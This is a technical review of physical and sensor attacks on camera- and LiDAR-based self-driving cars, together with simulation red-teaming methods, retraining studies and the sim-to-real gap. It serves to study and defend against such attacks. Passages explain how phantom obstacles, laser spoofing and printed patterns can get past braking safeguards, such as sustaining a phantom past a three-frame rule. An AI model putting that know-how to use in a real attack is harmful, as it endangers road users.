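The team then added three safeguards: a rule that an obstacle must appear in three consecutive frames before the car brakes hard, a limit on sudden changes in braking, and automatic slowing when detections become unstable.

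| Safeguard | Collisions | False emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Three-frame rule | Not reported separately | 63.7% fewer |
| Automatic slowing | From 27.3% to 9.4% of motorway runs with a vanishing car | Not reported separately |
| All three safeguards | 68.9% fewer across all situations | 54.1% fewer |

Automatic slowing seems worthwhile, since it prevented about two thirds of the collisions and lengthened travel time by only 6.8%. If the three-frame rule works equally well on the motorway, it would cut false braking there from 41.8% of runs to about 15%.

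But that result probably overstates how well the rule works. In 72.6% of the false-braking cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so at ten frames per second it would rarely have appeared in three frames. An attacker who can sustain a phantom for half a second would get past the rule. The study also doesn't report how often the rule made the car brake too late for a real obstacle.

It is also hard to explain why the emergency brake came on in 6.1% of runs under normal conditions. The brake should act only when the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds, but that time never fell below 1.6 seconds. Perhaps the controller estimated times well below the true values. The percentages are best treated as rough evidence that slowing down helps, not as a forecast for real cars.

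The car in the study had only one kind of sensor, so the study did not compare cautious driving with switching to a trusted sensor. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tried both approaches on TaxiNet, a system that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. When a monitor detected an unreliable image, one fallback steered by GPS instead. The other slowed the aircraft in steps until the images were reliable again, and stopped it if they stayed bad. Slowing down cut failures by 42%, and switching to GPS also clearly reduced the range of situations that led to failure. But there was no attacker, and the designers knew in advance that the camera was the faulty sensor and the GPS was correct.

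On the road, the choice depends on how likely the disputed obstacle is to be real. Let p be that probability, H the harm from hitting a real obstacle and S the harm from a needless stop. Braking is the better choice if

p > S/(H + S)

If a collision is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p, the probability that the obstacle is real, is above about 2%. When only the LiDAR reports an obstacle, p will usually be above that threshold, because cameras often miss real objects, as Deniz and Koçyiğit found.

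The same low threshold helps an attacker, who needs to create only a slight suspicion of an obstacle to stop the car. Raising the threshold would make forced stops harder but would also lead the car to ignore more real obstacles. Slowing down instead of stopping eases this trade-off because a needless slowdown does much less harm. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting a system's collision rate together with how often it uses its fallbacks, since a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly is of little use.

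## How does red teaming in simulation work?

Engineers who build a detector or a fallback rule need to know which attacks would still get past it, and they can't wait for someone to try one on a public road. Red teaming in simulation looks for those attacks in software, where a crash costs only computing time. It runs as a loop:

1. Choose a scene, set limits on what the attacker can do, and pick a measure of safety.
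2. Simulate what the sensors receive and run the car's whole driving software on it.
3. Score the run by how close the car came to an accident.
4. Change the attack in a way that may lower the score, and run it again.
5. When the car fails, find the cause and repair it.
6. Test the repaired car on attacks that played no part in the repair.

The second step needs closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what it senses next. Researchers can use a recorded drive to test whether an attack corrupts perception, but not how the car would respond. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested an attack on data that cars share with one another, first on recordings and then in the CARLA simulator, where the car perceived, planned and drove in every frame. The false data made the simulated car brake needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads.

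### Minimising a safety margin

In mathematical terms, the loop tries to

minimise m(x) over all x in X

Here x describes one attack, for example by the position and tilt of a mirror. The set X contains the attacks that are physically possible within the attacker's limits, and m(x) is the smallest safety margin at any moment of the run. A common margin is time to collision, which reaches zero in a crash.

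Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle, and a roadside laser hides that vehicle until the car is x metres away. The car takes 0.3 seconds to confirm the obstacle, then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Vehicle hidden until | Gap left when the car stops | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 19.8 m | 2.6 s |
| 30 m | 9.8 m | 1.8 s |
| 25 m | 4.8 m | 1.3 s |
| 20 m | None; impact at about 6 km/h | 0 s |

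In a search that starts at 40 metres, the margin shrinks as x gets smaller, so the search keeps reducing x until the car crashes. If the only scores were "crash" and "no crash", the first three runs would score the same, and the search would have no basis for choosing whether to increase or reduce x.

The result depends heavily on X. In one of Sato and colleagues' road tests, the laser had no measurable effect between 20 and 30 metres. If the engineer assumes that the attack stops working at 30 metres, the worst case is 1.8 seconds and the car passes, but the same car fails if a better laser works down to 20 metres.

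Each run also gives only an upper bound on the true minimum. A crash proves that the car can fail in the simulation, but X may still contain a worse attack even after a thousand safe runs.

Time to collision does not detect a car that stops when nothing is in its way, so a test for phantom attacks needs other measures as well. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software in Baidu's Apollo for three kinds of failure: hitting something, standing still for too long, and not completing the trip or an ordered emergency stop. Of the 520 hazardous runs it found, at most 113 were collisions, so a search for crashes alone would have missed at least 407.

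### Hostile traffic is a different test

Most research on "adversarial simulation" tests whether the car can avoid a crash when a hostile driver nearby cuts in or brakes hard, rather than attacking the car's sensors. The car can perceive the road accurately throughout such a test, whereas a sensor attack makes it perceive the road incorrectly.

*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent system. A user describes a dangerous situation in ordinary words. A language model turns this into a structured description of the scene, using similar examples from a library of urban traffic, and software converts the description into code for a simulator. A hostile vehicle then learns by trial and error to cause collisions. Next, the team freezes the hostile vehicle's behaviour and trains the car under test to avoid it. Successful escapes go back into the library.

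PCASim runs in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator that, as the team acknowledges, lacks multimodal sensing. The simulator produces no point clouds for a laser to corrupt and no images in which a printed pattern could appear, so a car that avoids every hostile driver in PCASim could still be easy to fool with a mirror.

Even when the simulation includes cameras, hostile traffic mostly tests planning. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, examined the collisions of DiffusionDrive, a driving model that plans directly from camera images. In 95.9% of them, the model had detected the other vehicle but still hit it, a serious fault that a consistency check between sensors would not fix.

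The search methods carry over from one kind of test to the other, which is why the traffic papers are still useful here.

### Random search

The simplest method is to test conditions at random. This requires no knowledge of the software and provides a good baseline, since a more complex method is worth using only if it finds more failures.

Kim and colleagues ran random search and their own guided search on Apollo for nine hours each. Random search found four distinct faults, all easy ones, within the first three hours and then kept finding them again. The guided search found ten. It changes the position, manoeuvre and speed of one other vehicle, then scores each run by how close the two vehicles came and how far the tested car strayed from its lane and heading. The next round of changes starts from the best-scoring runs.

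### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures matter more than others because they are more likely to happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. If a₁ to a_T are the disturbances at successive moments, it tries to

maximise log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(a_T), provided that the system fails

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied this to LiDAR perception. Their simplest test deletes laser points from one vehicle, each with a probability of 10%. Deleting n of m points then has probability

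0.1ⁿ × 0.9^(m − n)

so each extra deletion makes the sequence nine times less likely. The search therefore favours failures that need few deletions. It builds a tree of possible sequences, simulates where each branch leads, and spends more time on the promising ones.

In one scene, the search found that deleting 15 points at a single moment made the software misjudge the detected vehicle's heading by almost 180 degrees and predict that it would drive the opposite way. A conventional attack, which removed the most influential points in every frame, deleted 112 points and hid the vehicle completely, so it never revealed this error.

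The team then simulated rain on 123 nuScenes recordings. Their rain model deletes points, adds errors to distances and creates false reflections. In heavy rain, the search made the tracker fail in 51% of scenes, compared with 25% for random search with the same number of attempts. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%.

Rain and a spoofing laser cause similar errors in a point cloud, but an attacker can choose the worst moment to cause them. For a security test, an engineer would have to replace the probability of each disturbance with a measure of how hard it is for an attacker to produce. Otherwise the search would miss attacks that are easy to carry out but would never happen by chance.

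### Gradient methods

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the attack lowers the safety margin fastest. The search takes a small step that way and recalculates:

new x = x − η∇m(x)

where η is the step size. This usually needs far fewer attempts than random search, but the software must be able to calculate how a change in the attack affects every later stage, including the sensor data and the car's decisions.

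For a model that drives from images, that calculation would have to run through the image generator. Seyam and colleagues needed about 1.4 hours of graphics-processor time to generate one 5.4-second, six-camera clip, and a search might need 60 clips for one attack. They avoided this by calculating gradients through a copy of the driving model's decision-making part, which takes the true positions of nearby vehicles instead of images and needs little computing time.

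The search then adjusts the hostile vehicle's steering and acceleration to bring it onto the tested car's path at the right moment. Penalties keep the hostile vehicle on the road and limit it to manoeuvres a real vehicle could make. Such a search tends to find the same crash repeatedly, so the team sorted attacks into a grid by angle of approach and timing, which forced the search to try different kinds of attack. They also discarded the 15% of attacks that the car could not have escaped after a one-second reaction delay.

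Finding 50 scenes took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with an estimated 4,300 hours if the search had generated images for every candidate. This shortcut wouldn't work for a sensor attack, because the stand-in skips perception, which is the part that a laser or printed pattern deceives.

### Guided diffusion

Gradient search can also drift into absurd scenes, such as a driver who swerves across three lanes to hit the car. A diffusion model helps to prevent this. It learns from recorded traffic to turn random noise into realistic vehicle paths by removing the noise in small steps. Guidance nudges each step towards danger. In principle, it samples paths with probability

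p(x) ∝ q(x) × e^(−βE(x))

where q(x) is how common the path is in real traffic, E(x) is lower for more dangerous paths, and β sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose a cut-in is 100 times rarer than staying in lane, but its E is lower by 5. With β at 1, guidance multiplies its relative probability by e⁵ ≈ 148, so the sampler produces it about 1.5 times as often as staying in lane. A manoeuvre that real drivers never perform stays at zero.

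In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on nuPlan, a dataset with 1,500 hours of human driving. For cut-ins, E measures how far the hostile vehicle is from the centre of the tested car's lane, and for junctions it measures time to collision. The team aimed the hostile vehicle at where the tested car would be a moment later, because aiming at its current position often produced abrupt crashes that no planner could have avoided.

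Two planners were tested on 25 scenes in which another vehicle cut in and braked. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 4% to 23% for one planner and to 26% for the other. The planner with the better overall score in normal traffic fell from 84.7 to 54.0, while the other fell from 80.5 to 67.3. Neither planner tried to steer around the danger.

The team chose the 25 scenes by hand, and the difference between 23% and 26% is less than one scene. The rise from 4% is harder to dismiss. The planners again received true positions instead of sensor data. To attack sensors this way, researchers would need a model of realistic sensor disturbances instead of a model of realistic traffic.

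### Simulating a camera and a LiDAR

The CARLA simulator creates camera images with a game engine, which calculates each pixel's colour from 3D objects, surface textures and lights. It simulates LiDAR by tracing a ray through the same 3D world for each laser pulse and recording the first point where the ray hits a surface. It can then add noise to these points and drop some of them. Because both sensors use the same 3D objects, a parked car appears in the same place in the camera image and the LiDAR data.

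The simulated LiDAR is much cruder than the real sensor. By default, the strength of a return depends only on distance, so a matt black car and a reflective road sign at 30 metres return equally strong pulses. Each ray also ends at the first surface it hits, so a mirror looks like an ordinary solid board.

Newer neural simulators start from recordings of a real drive. They fit a 3D model to the recordings, often made of millions of small semi-transparent blobs, until images calculated from the model match the real ones. Engineers can then move the camera or insert a vehicle. This looks more realistic than a game engine, and some of these simulators, such as NeuRAD, also produce LiDAR data from the same model. Both colour and distance are typically weighted sums along a ray:

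colour = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …
distance = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

The weights depend on how opaque each part of the model is. The weighted sum can give the wrong distance at glass. If a window 10 metres away and a wall 20 metres away each have a weight of 0.5, the calculated distance is 15 metres, where there is nothing. A real LiDAR would normally report the window, the wall or both. A neural model also learns the scene under the lighting in which it was recorded, so it doesn't automatically show how a projector would change that scene.

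Neither kind of simulator includes physical attacks by default. The table lists what engineers have to add.

| Attack | In the camera image | In the LiDAR data |
|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern | Perspective, print colours, lighting and blur with distance | The shape of the board and how well it reflects infrared light |
| Spoofing laser | Usually nothing, if the camera filters out infrared light | Pulse timing, the rule for choosing between echoes, and errors in aiming at a moving car |
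| Mirror | The reflected scene | A second ray from the mirror to whatever it reflects |

*Safety2Drive* (2025), a collection of dangerous test scenarios, also lists materials, camera position, lighting and background as conditions that change how well a physical attack works.

Mirrors are the easiest to simulate incorrectly. A flat mirror forms an image of an object behind the glass, at the same position for every viewer. If the LiDAR detects a reflected wall 8 metres away, a camera that can see the same reflection will also show the wall as 8 metres away. The mirror study's CARLA model added false points only to the LiDAR data. A camera-LiDAR check tested that way would find a conflict that might not exist on the road, and would look more effective than it is.

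When simulating a laser attack, engineers can usually leave the camera image unchanged, but the LiDAR data is harder to simulate. In *ATLAS*, Mellon (2026) simulated both added and removed points in recordings of real drives and ran many current LiDAR models on them. Models that scored higher on standard tests tended to resist removal better but be fooled more easily by added points. One plausible reason is that a detector good at recognising a real car from a few points will also recognise a fake one. An engineer who tested only removal attacks would therefore tend to choose a model that is more vulnerable to added points.

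The simulated sensor should also resemble the one on the car. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* matched CARLA's LiDAR to the specification of the sensor used for its training data, so that it could use its detector without retraining it.

### Attacks on the whole car

An error in perception does not always change how the car drives. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested printed patches in the CARLA simulator on three complete driving programs that use cameras but no LiDAR. The attacker knew the neural network but not the rest of the software.

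Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs, but those designed to steer it out of its lane changed the network's output without moving the car off course. In one program, TCP, a rule overrides the planned direction if it differs too much from the GPS route. The steering attack succeeded only after the researchers switched that rule off. A second program, NEAT, stayed in its lane even without its rule, probably because of the controller that turns a planned path into steering. Testing the network alone would have made the steering attack look much more effective than it was.

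The stopping result depended on how the simulator rendered the patch. CARLA's daylight washes out a patch's colours, and patches designed without allowing for this had no effect. The team eventually switched off lighting on the patch so that it looked the same at any time of day. This makes the attack easier than it would be with a printed patch in real sunlight.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two programs that use both cameras and LiDAR, Transfuser and Interfuser. The attacks targeted only the cameras and were made without access to either program. The first blurs the image, as an attacker can do with sound. The second adds coloured stripes, imitating electromagnetic interference. The third, which is purely digital, alters pixels slightly so that an object detector reports ghost objects.

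Each car drove a 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
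|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Stronger ghost objects, every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| Stronger ghost objects, every 11th frame | 60 | 42 |
| Severe stripes, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Severe stripes, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe stripes, every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Constant blur reduced both scores to almost nothing, although the LiDAR data were correct throughout. Even blurring every 11th frame, about twice a second at 20 frames per second, made Transfuser crash. This is further evidence that learned fusion doesn't simply switch to the sensor that still works.

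The smaller differences are much weaker evidence, because Sahu and colleagues give one score per setting, on one route, and running one red light lowers the score by 30 points. Transfuser got stuck after about 3 metres with severe stripes in every frame, but drove perfectly with stripes in every fourth frame. Interfuser scored higher under several of the attacks than with no attack, because in normal conditions it stopped so often that it ran out of time. The safety controller that makes it so cautious probably also explains why it usually coped better with the attacks.

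The team's detector, which looks for inconsistencies between camera images, classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, with no false alarms, in 0.16 milliseconds each. The test route was new, but the detector had been trained on the same three attacks. Two comparison methods that flag unusual images without having seen any attacks could distinguish only the blur from normal driving, so recognising an unfamiliar attack may be much harder. The attacker also knew nothing about the detector. The team suggests switching to a backup controller after an alarm, but did not connect the detector to the car, so the study does not show whether it can prevent the failures found in simulation.

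### Does the repair hold up?

Some repairs are ordinary bug fixes. Kim and colleagues traced one failure to a rule that allows a lane change only if the lane centres are less than 3.8 metres apart. On the test map they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car never changed lanes and gave no warning. The team patched four of the 15 underlying faults they had found in Apollo, and all four failures disappeared with no apparent side effects.

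A neural network has no such line to correct, so engineers retrain it on its failures. Retraining may change which attacks are worst, so Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat the whole loop in *Evaluation as Evolution*. In each round, the software generates hostile traffic against the current driving model, simulates the results and retrains the model on them. They report substantial gains in robustness.

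The table gives figures from three studies of hostile traffic. The "before" column for *From Attacks to Curricula* is for a model trained only on recorded traffic.

| Study | Collisions or crashes before | After | Test used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCASim | 70.8% | 39.9% | The same hostile vehicle the car trained against |
| *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) | 40.3% | 33.3% | Generated hostile traffic |
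| Seyam and colleagues, SparseDrive | 28.0% | 12.2% | A separate collision benchmark |
| Seyam and colleagues, DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 19.2% | A separate collision benchmark |

PCASim has the largest drop in collisions but the weakest test, because the car may simply have learned the habits of one opponent. Zhang and colleagues' figures add up to 12 timed-out runs before training and 29 after, although they describe the number as stable. In some of the runs that avoided a collision, the car may have just stopped and stayed there.

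In *From Attacks to Curricula*, the crash rate depended on which attacks the car trained on. It fell to 35.8% with unrestricted attacks and to 33.3% with attacks that the car could have survived. Crashes in normal traffic also fell, from 18.7% to 14.8%. Survivable attacks probably work better because a car learns little from a crash it could not have avoided.

The evidence from Seyam and colleagues is the strongest, since they retrained each model on only 50 generated scenes and tested it on a benchmark that other researchers had built. Normal driving stayed largely as good as before. But the improvement was quite specific to the model, so a manufacturer can't expect to fix its own car by training on failures found in another manufacturer's. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on attacks designed against it, but by only 6.7 points after training on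 attacks designed against SparseDrive.

Training against one kind of attacker also protects only partly against new ones. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tested several trained models against hostile traffic from different generators, and each model tended to have its lowest collision rate against the generator it had trained with. The model trained on attacks of widely varying intensity completed more of its route than the others did against every generator, which suggests that variety in training helps. *RiskStage* (2026) reports that retraining on generated scenes reduced collisions in 119 separate hostile test scenes and improved closed-loop driving in a neural simulator, though that second test had only ten scenarios.

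There is much less evidence for sensor attacks. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes a printed camouflage that hides vehicles from camera-based detectors. Retraining on 500 examples restored much of the lost accuracy in every model tested, even though the test used different camera positions. But the test used the same kind of camouflage, and the models had no LiDAR. Retraining only partly protected Cao and colleagues' system against altered objects.

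None of these studies repaired a camera-LiDAR car and then tested it with an attack that the repair was not designed to stop. An engineer could do this by leaving a whole type of attack out of the repair, for example by repairing the car against printed patterns and lasers and then testing it with mirrors. The test should also include ordinary drives, because a car retrained to brake for hidden obstacles may start braking for shadows too.

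## Do simulated attacks predict what happens on the road?

A simulated crash predicts a real one only if the simulated attack changes the sensor data as a real attack would, and the resulting perception error persists through tracking, planning and braking.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between results in simulation and results with real sensors and vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two problems it can cause. A simulator can produce failures that would not happen in reality, so engineers waste time on faults in the simulator. It can also miss failures that would happen, which creates false confidence.

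### Physics that simulators leave out

Most simulated laser attacks add points to the LiDAR data at chosen coordinates. A real attacker has to time a laser pulse for each point. Sato and colleagues found that the randomised timing of newer LiDARs scatters these points so much that most attempts to fake a car fail. A simulation that leaves out this scatter greatly overstates the danger to newer LiDARs.

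Khan and colleagues list other things that CARLA and similar simulators do not model well enough for attack tests. These include how a laser beam spreads with distance, how the LiDAR processes incoming light, which wavelengths the camera accepts, and what happens when a sensor saturates.

Saturation, where light exceeds the brightest value a camera can record, can erase an attack. In an ordinary digital image, that value is 255. Suppose a patch of road has a brightness of 200, and a projected pattern adds 60 in its dark stripes and 100 in its bright ones. The camera records both sums, 260 and 300, as 255, so the stripes disappear. Very strong light can also spill into neighbouring pixels. Khan and colleagues' simulation left out both effects.

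Bad weather, by contrast, can make a test in clear air understate the danger, if the attacker can still aim. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that fog, heavy rain and snow weaken both LiDAR and attacks on it, but the two need not weaken equally. Suppose an attacker's laser stands beside a pedestrian, and fog removes half the light between them and the car. The attacker's pulse crosses the fog once and keeps half its strength, while the LiDAR's own pulse crosses it twice, so the echo keeps only a quarter. An attack that works by overpowering the echo is then twice as strong relative to it as in clear air.

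Simulations that leave out reflections can also make a car look safer than it is. CARLA's default settings omit them, so a search for attacks would never find the phantom obstacle, created by a mirror, that stopped a real car running Autoware.

### The same drive in simulation and in reality

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran matching tests with a small indoor car and a simulated copy of it. The car had a camera and, instead of a full LiDAR, a short-range depth sensor. One driving program steered directly from camera images, while the other found obstacles in the depth data and planned a path around them.

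The team also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while software draws virtual obstacles into its sensor data. The tests included no attacks. The table gives the share of runs in which the car left the track or hit an obstacle.

| Course and program | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard course, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
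| Unfamiliar room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the simulator underestimated the first program and overestimated the second. To find out why it had missed the second program's failures, the researchers gave that program the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the earlier failures came from perception. The simulator had missed them because its clean depth data made perception too easy.

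The simulated car also moved inaccurately, making left turns about 45% too tight, for example. But correcting its movement did not solve the problem. When the real car drove using only simulated sensor data, the camera program still failed all five times on the hard course.

These are small numbers from a toy-sized car, but the mixed-reality tests matched the real failure count every time. An engineer could use the same method to insert a phantom object into a full-size car's sensor data on an empty test track. That would test everything after the sensor, but not whether an attacker could get the false signal into the sensor.

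Few studies run the same attack both in simulation and on the road. Cheng and colleagues came close with a road patch that lowered pedestrian detection scores by 60% in the CARLA simulator and by 68% in photographs of a real print. The two measures differ, but there is no sign that the patch worked better in simulation. Cao and colleagues' altered cone also escaped detection with real sensors, although only as a miniature at very short range.

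### What neural reconstruction adds

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 132 compare simulation directly with reality. Only 61 report more than one kind of measure, such as image quality together with driving behaviour. A simulator can therefore look realistic even if nobody has checked that a car behaves the same way in it as on the road.

Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) checked both in *Cam2Sim*. Their tool rebuilds a recorded drive in CARLA, including the road and the parked cars. It then uses Gaussian splatting, which models a scene as semi-transparent blobs, to generate realistic camera images as the simulated car moves.

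The test used a 450-metre residential street in Munich and a program that steered from camera images at 20 km/h. The real car completed the street in all three runs. The simulated car failed all three with CARLA's ordinary images, each time after about a fifth of the route, which made the program look much worse than it was. With the reconstructed images, the simulated car completed all three.

The simulator matched the real car less closely than the completion rate suggests. The simulated car was outside its driving corridor at 67% of the measured positions, by about half a metre on average, which matters when passing a pedestrian. The real car never left the corridor. It also never failed on this street, so a simulator that made driving too easy would have matched its completion rate just as well.

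Cam2Sim mainly provides a more realistic background for attack tests. The study included no attacks or moving traffic, and the driving program used no LiDAR. Reconstructed images also tend to get worse away from the recorded path, and a car under attack may well leave that path.

### How tracking and braking absorb an error

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often the detector missed the sign on each stretch of road. They then removed detections at the same rates in a driving simulator, where a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers drove the car at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

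Of the five combinations of attack and detector tested, the most effective made the detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over distance. None of the five made the car run the sign in any trial.

The 71.2% is misleading because it counts distances beyond 20 metres as successes for the attack, although the detector in that test, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign that far away. An unaltered sign scores 66% by the same calculation.

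Tracking explains much of the rest. With the tracker settings the team took from Apollo, the car starts tracking a sign after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign in a share p of frames, and the misses are independent, then

chance of six misses in a row = p⁶

At 60% this is about 5%, and at 98% it is 89%. Tracking therefore stops most mediocre attacks but does little against very reliable ones.

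The distance at which an attack hides the sign also matters. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. One of the attacks hid the sign in only about 10% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was nearly certain to be tracking it in time to brake.

The team then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which the car has to decide to brake. Violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average. With one redesigned attack, the car ran the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph, even though the detector it targeted missed the sign only 62% of the time over all distances. The miss rate was higher, at 71.2%, for the earlier attack that had caused no violations.

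Even without the redesign, the same attack could succeed against a car that brakes gently. At 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, the attack caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s², but caused violations in 20% of runs when it could brake at only 3.4 m/s². At the lower rate, the car needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the attack works better.

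The zero result for stop signs also does not hold for pedestrians. The researchers tested a T-shirt pattern from earlier work that hides its wearer from a camera, without redesigning it. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average. With the YOLO v3 detector, the collision rate was 0% at 25 mph, 50% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph.

Even these results may understate the danger, because the simulator removed detections independently at random. On the road, successive frames look alike, so misses tend to come in runs, and a run of misses makes a tracker drop an object.

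### How later stages amplify an error

Because a self-driving car predicts how objects will move, a fake object can make it brake even from a distance. Spoofing a LiDAR is hardest close to the car, where a convincing object needs many points. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead create a moving phantom farther away. If a phantom 30 metres away appears to approach at 10 metres per second, the car would predict a collision in three seconds and might brake hard. The attacker would have to keep the phantom's movement consistent over many frames.

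They also used nuScenes recordings to test three other ways small errors could grow. In one, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started tracking a motorcycle, which had too little history for the software to predict its path. The detector still reported an object in the right place throughout, so a test that counted only missed objects would have shown no fault. In another, an error of less than a metre in the self-driving car's own position made another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards it. These are single examples, and none involved driving a car.

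Simplified software that connects a detector, a tracker and a predictor without the full system's rules for when to use them may also be vulnerable to attacks that would fail against the full system. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that prediction software expects the car to move, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that Apollo would not run a prediction for a stationary car. Another attack targets a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

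### Attacks on commercial cars

Much of the same team later tested four recent models of commercial cars from leading brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at NDSS in 2025). They designed sign-hiding attacks of three published types against publicly available detectors, then tried the printed signs on the cars. The tests were black-box because the manufacturers' software is secret.

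Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs. With three attacks and two source detectors, this made 30 combinations. The researchers ran each one three times.

| Attack | Published success on academic models it was not designed for | Combinations that fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
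| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

Overall, the academic results overstated the danger almost eightfold. Their ranking of the attacks was also wrong. The attack with the highest published success rate failed against every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs.

An older paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported printed speed limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. The two results are compatible, since success seems to depend heavily on which system is attacked.

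Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the low success rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second, and cleared it only once they had driven past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could read it. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. With n independent chances to read the sign and a success rate of p at each,

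chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ
chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 50% and n is 5, these come to 3% and 97%. Memory protects real signs but makes false ones more dangerous. The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs.

Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did have it.

The cars also drove in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at only 5 mph for safety. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The extra time gave the cameras far more chances to read the sign, so hiding it from them may be easier at normal speeds. The cars used driver-assistance systems, so the results may not apply to robotaxis, which have more sensors.

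### How much of the research includes real tests

Only 15 of the 48 attack papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed include real-world tests, and fewer still vary the weather and light. Of the seven that attack fused perception, three corrupt only one sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed 59 attacks on detection or localisation and found that only four had been evaluated against a system that fuses sensors.

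Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of real-world tests mostly to cost and difficulty. These tests need a closed track, a safety driver and an expensive instrumented car, and an attack on several sensors must also be precisely synchronised. As a result, camera-LiDAR cars have had the fewest realistic tests, even though they need them most.

### What clean runs prove

Suppose a car completes thousands of simulated runs without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a streak 5% of the time is

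p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attack that failed in all three runs against a commercial car could still have had a true success rate above one half, so three runs are weak evidence that the car resists it. In the stop-sign simulations, ten runs at one speed without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

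After 3,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Rare events such as fatal crashes require far more testing. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of road testing to show that a self-driving car's fatality rate is comparable to human drivers'. For example, an engineer would need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to be fairly confident that the rate is below one per 100 million kilometres.

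The bound also requires the runs to be independent samples of the conditions the engineer cares about. Repeating one junction 3,000 times with tiny variations provides little evidence about other junctions. If the simulator omits reflections, no number of runs will show how the car responds to a mirror.

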